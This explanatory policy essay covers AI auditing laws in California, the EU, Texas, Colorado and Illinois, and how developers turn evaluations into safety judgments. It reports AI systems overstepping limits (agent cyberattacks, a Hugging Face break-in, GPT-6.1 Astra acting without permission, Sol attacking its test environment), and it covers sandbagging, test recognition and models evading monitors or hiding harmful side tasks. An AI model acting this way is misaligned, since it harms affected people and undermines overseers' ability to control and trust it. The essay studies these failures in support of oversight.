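Earlier versions of bills on frontier models, companion chatbots and health software all required outside audits, but legislators removed the requirement each time. Business groups opposing an earlier version of AB 1405 called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and said it had no standard procedures or rules of professional conduct. SB 813 and AB 1405 begin to address that objection by determining who counts as an auditor, but they let companies decide whether to commission an audit.

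### The September order and the November proposals

Nine days after Newsom signed the two laws, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved the agency's deadline for publishing the IVO criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. It also set a deadline of 1 December 2027 for the work that Mondaq identifies as the auditor registry.

He also asked for advice on much stronger rules, including auditors working inside AI companies and independent checks of the safety documents that developers must file. He suggested a "kill switch" for the most capable models, with an IVO verifying "on an ongoing basis" that it works. One successful test of the switch would be poor evidence that it would stop a later model that had learned to get around it.

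The agency published its recommendations on 16 November. The main change, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), is that the state would set baseline safety standards and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News) reports that licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings.

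The agency's advisers also addressed the pressure that Saurous described. According to CalMatters, they suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies, and that the state should be able to revoke the licences of insufficiently independent auditors. Auditors have less reason to be lenient if they don't depend on the company for their next contract.

None of this is law. Wiblin, who argues for adopting the plan in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, notes that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through. In the same week as Newsom's announcement, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. SB 813 had not taken effect when the attacks happened, so OpenAI is very unlikely to have had an audit that met SB 813's conditions.

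### A standard that the developer writes

California's main law on the most capable AI models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies in full to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on new models before releasing them.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lists topics that a developer's safety framework must cover, such as security and the use of outside evaluators. But the developer decides which capabilities would make a model dangerous enough to need further protection, how to test for them, and what counts as a pass.

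Suppose one developer promises ten evaluations in its framework, including laboratory trials with outside biologists, and another promises three sets of multiple-choice questions. If the first runs nine evaluations and the second runs all three question sets, only the second has followed its framework. Following a framework shows that a developer kept its promises, but not that it did more to reduce risk than a competitor that broke one.

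A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A developer that expects to fail one of its own tests could therefore weaken the test and comply with the new version. Critics and regulators could see the change, but they would have to argue about whether it was justified.

California's law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether they are following their frameworks, and the state attorney general can seek civil penalties. But incident reports and companies' assessments of risks from internal use are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders can't use these documents to check what a company says.

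An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Even that audit would have assessed only whether the developer followed its own protocol. An auditor could have found that the developer fully complied with the three sets of multiple-choice questions without considering whether the questions were any good.

Lawmakers have good reasons to require frameworks and to let developers write their own, but these reasons don't make compliance with a framework evidence that the model is safe. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that companies have much of the relevant expertise and that lawmakers who write detailed rules too early may lock in bad ones. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for later policy, with government bodies checking the companies' claims. Publishing a framework also turns a vague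 promise into something an official can enforce.

### The European Union's presumption

The EU AI Act sets requirements and lets technical standards fill in the details. For high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the requirements cover risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and security, among other things. In most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider assesses its own system. Outside assessment is more common for biometric systems and for products that already need it under other EU laws.

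Article 40 of the EU AI Act gives AI systems the same limited presumption of compliance that toys get from harmonised standards. A recruitment company that follows a harmonised standard on quality management is presumed to comply in its management procedures, but not in the accuracy of its software or the suitability of its data. Regulators can rebut even that presumption with evidence that the company doesn't comply.

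The presumption also requires a finished standard. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to finish the main standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The draft on quality management was the first to reach public consultation, in October 2025. A company that follows a draft gets no presumption until the Commission lists the finished standard in the Official Journal.

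The delay pushed back the law's high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Benchmark mappings such as COMPL-AI are not harmonised standards, so a good score on one does not create a presumption of conformity.

Under Article 82, if a national regulator finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the regulator must require the company to remove the risk. For example, software that ranks emergency calls might satisfy every requirement but underrate the urgency of calls from people who speak a regional dialect. The regulator could demand a fix without proving that the company broke a rule.

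The Act therefore treats compliance and safety as different questions, as British law does when it bans driving a dangerous car even if it has a valid MOT. Regulators can't foresee every risk when they write the requirements, and without Article 82 they would have to leave a known danger in use until someone changed the rules. A company might object that it can't plan around a law that allows regulators to act against a compliant product, but other governments and the Commission must be told about each decision, and the Commission reviews whether it was justified.

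### The Code of Practice and the Commission's own tests

Providers of general-purpose models, which companies can adapt to many uses, have had separate duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, for example, and providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, those serious enough to affect the whole EU market.

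Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. Martino Lena (2026) writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that signing the code creates a "presumption of compliance". But under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, providers can use an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, and only compliance with that standard gives them a presumption of conformity.

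The Code states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Signing it proves even less, since a signatory can break its commitments. A provider that doesn't use the Code has to show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. Signatories have a clearer way to show compliance, and the Commission must take their commitments into account when setting any fine.

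Like SB 53, the Code leaves important choices to providers. They must define levels of risk and explain which they will accept, but Martino Lena argues that they keep much discretion over what counts as an adequate explanation. Her example is how OpenAI scored its tests of GPT-6 Astra's capabilities. Astra sometimes refused a dangerous task, which left it unclear whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes because it would rather overestimate the model's abilities than miss one.

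The way an evaluation counts refusals can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a model completes 10 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 50 and refuses 40. Its capability score is 50% if refusals count as successes and 10% if they count as failures. With a danger threshold of 30%, the model passes only if refusals count as failures. OpenAI chose the more cautious rule and disclosed it, but Martino Lena points out that the company's report doesn't present this as a judgment about which error to prefer. She wants the EU to publish a list of the points at which providers make such judgments, so that regulators can compare them.

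Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to check a provider's results by demanding documents and running its own evaluations, and to request corrective measures. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, and it can appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern about such a risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce it under Article 93. A provider could therefore follow the Code, pass its own tests and still have to change its model because the Commission's evaluators found a problem that those tests missed.

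That power is useful only if the Commission's evaluators are at least as good as the provider's. Otherwise the Commission could repeat the provider's mistake and report a clean result. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside AI companies, which would help with access. She doubts that access is enough while companies still decide what "safe" means.

### Texas and Colorado reward finding problems

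American states have also written defences into AI laws, but the most interesting ones help companies that find a violation through testing. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans, among other things, developing or using AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

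In Texas, a company can avoid liability for a violation it discovers through its own testing, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. It can also avoid liability for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risks, such as the one published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

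If two companies' systems have the same illegal feature, the one that finds it through thorough testing can use the defence, but the one that passes a superficial test can't, because it discovered nothing. This gives companies a reason to make their tests difficult. The law separately presumes that companies used reasonable care, without requiring a test, and gives them 60 days to fix a violation after the attorney general notifies them.

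Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, combined a similar defence with a presumption. In 2025, legislators postponed it to June 2026 and continued to debate replacing it, so the 2024 text shows how such a defence can work but may not describe companies' current duties. The act required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing.

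Under the 2024 text, a company that met its duties under the Act, such as assessing a system's impact and reviewing it every year, would be presumed to have used reasonable care. The attorney general could rebut this presumption, perhaps by showing that the company ignored complaints about a group its assessment had overlooked. A company that discovered a violation through testing or review had a separate defence if it also fixed the problem and followed a recognised risk framework.

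The presumption of reasonable care concerned the company's conduct, not the fairness of its results. This made sense because companies can control their own procedures more easily than they can guarantee that no discrimination will occur. But a lender could carry out every assessment competently and still use a system that discriminated. Similarly, an employer can complete the bias audit under New York City's Local Law 144 and still use an unlawful tool.

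### Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois's SB 315 largely copies California's SB 53 but goes further by requiring frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin in 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

The auditor must decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, describe any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must set out the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. State officials can read the report, and the developer must publish a summary. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions no presumption or defence for a developer that gets a favourable report.

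A favourable report would be better evidence than a developer's own claim that it had followed its framework. But "substantially" allows some breaches, and in both Illinois and California the developer writes much of the framework it must follow. An auditor checking compliance can find that a company ran all the tests it promised without judging whether those tests could detect a dangerous model.

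Some proposals would have auditors judge whether a developer's framework is adequate. A draft federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require licensed auditors to do so and to check the developer's compliance twice a year. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators publish reviews of developers' risk reports, including any disagreement about how serious the risks are. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, arguing that a regulator should be able to block the release of the most capable models, which he compared to aircraft. According to Tam, none of the federal proposals for compulsory rules has become law.

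At the federal level, companies have made voluntary commitments. President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord gives signatories no legal defence for a good audit, and refusing an audit does not break the law. Laws against deception could still apply if a company lied to customers about its audit.

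### What each law makes of a pass

| Law | What someone must test or examine | Who does it | What a pass proves in law | What can rebut it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nothing; a voluntary audit covers controls needed for state law | An auditor the company hires | Nothing conclusive; the audit is evidence in a claim of harm | Any relevant evidence |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, using methods the developer chooses | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | The developer followed its own framework | Evidence of a broken commitment or a misleading statement |
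| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The Act's requirements for the system and its provider | Usually the provider; an outside body in some cases | Presumed conformity, if a harmonised standard covers the requirement | Evidence of non-compliance; regulators can also act on a risk without it |
| EU Code of Practice | Documentation and copyright duties, plus systemic risks for the most capable models | The provider, sometimes with outside evaluators | An accepted way to show compliance, but not conclusive | Documents or evaluations obtained by the Commission |
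| Texas AI law | No general testing duty | The company, if it chooses | No special protection; finding a violation can provide a defence | Evidence from the attorney general can rebut the general presumption of care |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 text | The risk of discrimination in important decisions | The companies that develop and use the system | Presumed reasonable care, if the company met all its duties | Evidence that the company was careless |
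| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the law and internal controls, every year from 2028 | An independent auditor | The auditor's opinion that the developer substantially complied | Evidence of a material breach |
| White House accord | Internal controls, by voluntary agreement | The company and an external auditor | Nothing | No legal effect to rebut |

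## How developers argue from many evaluations to a judgment of safety

California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice largely leave developers to decide which abilities would make a model dangerous and how to test for them. Before a release, a developer has narrow results, such as a score on a hacking benchmark and the notes of biologists who tried to get dangerous help from the model. The developer must then decide whether these results justify the much broader claim that the model is acceptably safe to release.

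### From a threat to a decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers usually argue from evaluations to a judgment of safety. Evaluators work out how a model could cause serious harm, for example by helping criminals break into a power company. They choose proxy tasks that a model would have to be able to do to cause that harm, then try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer responds, for example by delaying release until the risk has been dealt with. If the model fails, the developer infers that it probably lacks the dangerous ability.

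The level of ability at which a developer has promised to act is called a capability threshold. Developers usually define thresholds in words, so someone also has to decide which test results would show that a model has reached one. Each step depends on an assumption:

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Describe the threat | The evaluators have thought of every important way the model could cause harm |
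| Choose the tasks | Any model that could cause the harm could also do the tasks |
| Test the model | The evaluators brought out everything relevant that the model can do |
| Compare with a threshold | The threshold is no higher than the level at which the model becomes dangerous |
| Decide | The developer's response reduces the risk enough |

The first three assumptions are on Barnett and Thiergart's list, and the other two follow from using a threshold to make a decision.

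Evaluators can easily mistake one way of causing harm for a necessary step. Suppose a model fails every time they test whether it can break into a computer by exploiting a software flaw. It could still help someone break into a power company if it can write emails that persuade employees to give away their passwords.

Developers also use evaluations to decide whether it is safe to train a stronger model. They look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This also assumes that the dangerous ability can't develop without the precursor, and that the gap between them is long enough for someone to notice the precursor and stop training. Barnett and Thiergart point out that both abilities might have a common cause and appear together.

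Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review the justifications, and stop development if the justifications are inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". They also argue that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions. A regulator who agreed with them would have to halt much of the work on the most capable models.

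### What a failed task shows

A rule-out argument has a valid form. If every model that could cause the harm can do a certain task, and this model can't do the task, then this model can't cause the harm. But evaluators observe only that the model didn't do the task when they tested it, which is weaker than showing that it can't.

A second paper by Barnett and Thiergart, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. One success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that one combination of prompts, tools and computing budget didn't work, and there are always others to try.

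On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws in one category, buffer overflows. Researchers on Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model a better set-up, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with repeated attempts. An evaluator who had used the 5% figure to rule out a dangerous ability would have been badly wrong.

Even a lower bound applies only to the kind of task the evaluators used. A model's score on a standard set of security questions could be a poor guide to how it would do against a real company's network.

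Failing to find an ability is still some evidence that a model lacks it, and Barnett and Thiergart don't claim otherwise. Suppose a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and testers would find it 80% of the time if the model had it. If they don't find it, the chance that the model has it falls from 50% to about 17%. But it is hard to know whether the 80% figure is right. Developers can get some idea by training a model to hide an ability and asking a separate team to find it, but an ability that someone hid on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one nobody knows about.

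How thorough testers need to be depends on the threat. To rule out misuse, they only need to be better than the people who might misuse the model. This is possible in principle because a developer can give its testers a version without safety training and let them train it further, while the public gets only a monitored service. The advantage disappears if someone steals the model or the developer lets anyone download it.

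A model acting on its own is harder to assess because it might use abilities that no human has managed to bring out. It might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Training a model on examples can force it to show abilities that people already understand, but this doesn't work for attacks that humans haven't yet invented, because there are no examples to train on.

### Margins, expert testers and staged release

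Developers can reply that their decisions don't require a perfect upper bound. One answer is to set the threshold well below the dangerous level. The margin then has to cover both the ability that the testers missed and whatever the model gains before the next test. If A is the score at which the developer acts, D is the dangerous score, e is the ability the testers missed and g is the gain before the next test, the developer needs

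A + e + g < D.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 and the developer acts at 50. The model scores just under 50, better prompting would add 10 points, and further training adds 15 before the next test. Its real ability is then just under 75, so the margin is large enough. If better prompting would add 20 points instead, its real ability is just under 85, and it has become dangerous without anyone noticing. GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows rose by 66 points on the first attempt alone, which is more than most margins could cover.

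Another answer is to have specialists do the testing. They can spot a promising but incomplete attempt that an automatic scorer would count as a failure, and then help the model finish it. But outside specialists need time, and Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

Developers can also release a model in stages, starting with a small group of trusted users. If these users discover an ability that the tests missed, the developer can add safeguards before more people get access. A company can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download. Staged release doesn't protect against harm during training or internal use. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation, before any release.

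Finally, developers can learn from monitoring how people use a model. But monitoring usually detects a problem only after it has begun, which may be too late for a catastrophe. Ordinary conversations also contain little evidence about what the model could do for a determined attacker.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

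- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits of every level of severity, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this conclusion on a few days of internal evaluations and the views of experts. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training.

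"Cannot rule out" means that the evidence is not enough to exclude a danger. OpenAI had not shown that Astra was dangerous, but it acted as if Astra might be. Anthropic had made a similar decision in 2025, when it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help with weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) records that the company released the model with the stricter safeguards.

Acting on doubt in this way answers part of Barnett and Thiergart's objection, since the developer doesn't wait for proof of danger. But something still has to raise the doubt, and if poor elicitation makes a model look weak, its results may never be worrying enough to start the process.

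OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) says that the company had gathered more evidence and now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. That score was weak evidence that Astra met the threshold, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws and Astra might have seen the benchmark's flaws in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

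The most direct evidence came from expert-led assessments. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that started when the browser opened a file. The attack escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also found several flaws in a well-protected operating system and used them to give an ordinary user account full control.

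These are lower bounds, which are what someone needs to show that a model is dangerous. But OpenAI still had to use judgment, because its threshold refers to "many" critical systems and its examples of complete attacks concern one browser and one operating system. The company inferred that Astra could do the same elsewhere. If that was wrong, some users faced unnecessary restrictions, but wrongly deciding that Astra was below the threshold might have led OpenAI to release a powerful hacking tool with too little protection.

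OpenAI released the model despite this finding. Its framework allowed the release of a Critical model if safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough, so the company also had to argue that its safeguards were sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. If the attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would still have an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore also relied on classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities.

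OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack on its own initiative. It gave the models very hard hacking tasks, like those in the Hugging Face incident, and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't use the rule of three to work out how high Astra's true rate could be. A company is also likely to train and test hardest against the kind of accident it has just had.

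The launch document, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by Sol. But Astra was less likely to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning, and when OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Part of the drop in flags could therefore be due to the monitors missing more misbehaviour. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra respected restrictions more often than Sol, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was real.

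On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) added a note to Astra's system card, the document that describes the model's tests and results. The company had updated some of its alignment evaluations since the model's launch, and the card now included Astra's results on the new versions. Anyone comparing Astra with a later model has to check that both results come from the same version of the evaluation.

### Anthropic's decisions on Claude Opus 5.5

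Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The company has one threshold for AI research and two for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

| Threshold | Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1: significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon | Treated as reached | Similar ability to earlier models that Anthropic had treated this way |
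| CB-2: replace scarce human expertise in developing a new weapon | Not reached | Weaknesses that experts found when they tested the model |
| AI research: replace research staff, or double the pace of progress | Not reached | An internal engineering test, and no sustained doubling in Anthropic's own pace |

The CB-1 finding is a precaution. Anthropic (2026) says in its summary of an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, that it is difficult to be fully confident that any model has passed this threshold. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from 2025, neither showed nor ruled out a doubling in beginners' odds of success. Anthropic still applied the CB-1 safeguards to Opus 5.5, including classifiers that check conversations as they happen.

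Automated tests couldn't settle the CB-2 question, because Opus 5.5 scored about the same as Mythos 5.1 and Anthropic still had to decide what such scores meant. Anthropic relied mainly on experts who had tried using the model for this kind of work. They found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on papers' abstracts. It also made scientific mistakes that users without the right expertise didn't notice. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't replace a rare specialist.

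This rule-out argument is more informative than a low score because the experts could say what the model did badly. The argument also depends on how the CB-2 threshold is defined. Anthropic had reworded the threshold earlier in 2026 and called the change a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording was about helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources, while the new wording requires a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists.

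A model below CB-2 can still offer serious help with new weapons, because it can help a team of experts a great deal without being able to replace any of them. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic also limited access to some biology research abilities in Opus 5.5, even though it had found that model to be below CB-2.

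Anthropic also relied on comparisons between models. It called its decision on Mythos 5 much less clear than earlier ones. It then found that Mythos 5.1 was modestly better on automated tests but had the same important weaknesses, and that Opus 5.5 had not overcome them. It placed Sonnet 5.5 below the threshold because that model was less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests. With such comparisons, as with the FDA's 510(k) reviews, a mistake about the first product can carry over to later ones. Several modest gains can also add up to a large one. For Opus 5.5, though, Anthropic also considered new tests by experts.

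To assess AI research ability, Anthropic used a test built from engineering problems that its own staff had solved. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%. The 29-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so the argument depends mostly on whether 85% is the right threshold and whether better elicitation could close the gap.

Anthropic added that outside testing by METR was consistent with its conclusion. METR (2026) says it had ten business days of access, used five tasks for its capability tests, and examined whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic. It states that the work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" in the company's policies, and that its summary doesn't assess the model's alignment. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit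 it before METR approved the final text. Anthropic's sentence is accurate, but it doesn't mean that METR certified the conclusion.

A good overall result can also hide a weakness in one area. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit. In a separate test as a coding agent, without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared.

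### Joining the results in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The author starts with the main claim and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. A good safety case also addresses known objections.

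Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument of this kind about misalignment, the risk that a model acts in ways its developer didn't intend. The argument has eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely. Another claim, which is also the first assumption on Barnett and Thiergart's list, is that the company has thought of enough of the ways harm could happen.

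Joining claims in this way lowers confidence in the conclusion, as it does in the argument from a pass to compliance. If a conclusion requires five claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all five are true is 77% if the claims are independent. If they are not, it could be as low as 75%, because the five 5% chances of error can add up to 25%. To be at least 95% sure of the conclusion however the claims are related, the developer needs to be 99% sure of each.

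Extra evidence for a single claim has the opposite effect. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that unknown, general misalignment is very unlikely:

- its experience with earlier models
- experiments in which it deliberately used bad training methods
- a review of how it trained these particular models
- its tests of the models' alignment

It describes each reason as making such misalignment "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely", but the combined claim is stronger.

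That can be sound reasoning. Suppose a model is at first equally likely to have such misalignment or not, and each piece of evidence is twice as likely to turn up if it doesn't. Four independent pieces multiply the odds of no misalignment by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, which raises its probability from 50% to 94%. If all four depend on the same fact, they count as one piece, and the probability rises only to 67%.

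Anthropic's four reasons probably fall between these extremes. Its good experience with earlier models depends partly on alignment tests they passed. If models can recognise such tests, both the old results and the new ones may be too favourable. The company lists this among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibility that models are better at acting covertly than it believes.

Safeguards can also make up for doubt about a claim. If there is a 5% chance that a model is misaligned and a 40% chance that the safeguards would then fail to prevent a catastrophe, the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment is 0.05 × 0.40, or 2%. The 40% has to be the failure rate for a misaligned model. Such a model might try to defeat the safeguards, so tests on a cooperative model could make them look stronger than they are.

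For example, Anthropic tested whether Opus 5.5 could carry out a hidden, harmful task while doing an assigned job. A monitor that could read the model's reasoning almost always caught it. On one test in which the monitor couldn't read the reasoning, the model succeeded 49% of the time. Anthropic's monitors normally read the reasoning, so the first result is the relevant one for now. But a claim that monitoring will prevent harm also depends on later models continuing to reveal their plans, and OpenAI found Astra less likely to do so than Sol.

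The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had a safety case, but in 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. He found that a proper safety case could have prevented the accident.

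A developer under pressure to release a model could make the same mistake, and could hide a weak claim in a long document. Still, critics can do more with a safety case than with a list of scores, because they can challenge one claim, such as the independence of Anthropic's four reasons, and show how much of the conclusion depends on it. Anthropic has published something close to the list of assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart asked for. Barnett and Thiergart also wanted outside experts to judge the justifications, and development to stop if the experts weren't satisfied. Anthropic's publication doesn't by itself give outsiders that power.

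### Whether tests can certify safety

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed experts from companies, universities and civil society for *Under the radar?*, its 2024 study of AI evaluations. It concluded that evaluations are useful but can't establish on their own that a model, or a product built on it, is safe for people in real conditions. Many of the experts thought that a test could show a model to be unsafe but could never prove it safe. One reason the institute gives is that a model's safety also depends on who uses it, what they use it for and how well the safeguards work.

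The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in pre-release tests and how they behave in practice. It adds that reliable testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. If so, a developer could miss a dangerous ability even after careful testing.

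Outside evaluators who spoke to NPR were also cautious. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, said that people don't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that results become less accurate as systems grow more complex. Conrad Stosz of Transluce said it was hard to tell at any given time whether the evaluations were sufficient, but he considered them among the best evidence the industry has about its models' safety.

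These positions are compatible if certifying safety means guaranteeing it, which no test can do for an aircraft either. Aviation regulators certify aircraft because, besides test results, they have engineers' understanding of why a wing holds and a century of crash investigations. AI developers shape their models through training and often don't know what a model can do until they test it, so they have to rely more on test results. An official could still approve a model for a stated use, with stated safeguards, after judging the remaining risk acceptable. That would be a judgment about the whole safety case, and a different official could reasonably disagree.

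Independence matters to that judgment, as it does in the arithmetic, because an outside evaluator who chooses the tasks can catch mistakes that the developer would repeat. An evaluator who has to use the developer's tests and work within the access and timetable it sets will share some of its blind spots. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. He wants laws to require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be.

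### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October 2026. In late September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said that the company had dropped the plan. In internal tests, the model had sometimes done things it had no permission to do.

This failure was enough to decide the matter. Any argument that the release was safe depended on the claim that the model stays within its limits, because customers give such models access to their files and accounts. The tests contradicted that claim, and good results on biology or hacking couldn't make up for that. OpenAI didn't have to estimate how often the model would cause harm, or show that it would cause any.

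Passing an evaluation would have left OpenAI with most of its work to do. GPT-6 Astra did not try to attack the surrounding systems in the company's tests, but OpenAI still had to consider misuse, build monitoring and restrict access before releasing the model.

The failure could have been a false alarm if the tests were stricter than real use requires or the model misinterpreted what it was allowed to do. OpenAI could check by changing the tests and running them again, but this would cause a delay. If OpenAI trains the model further and it then passes, the evaluators will need to vary the tests, as California's regulator did with Volkswagen.
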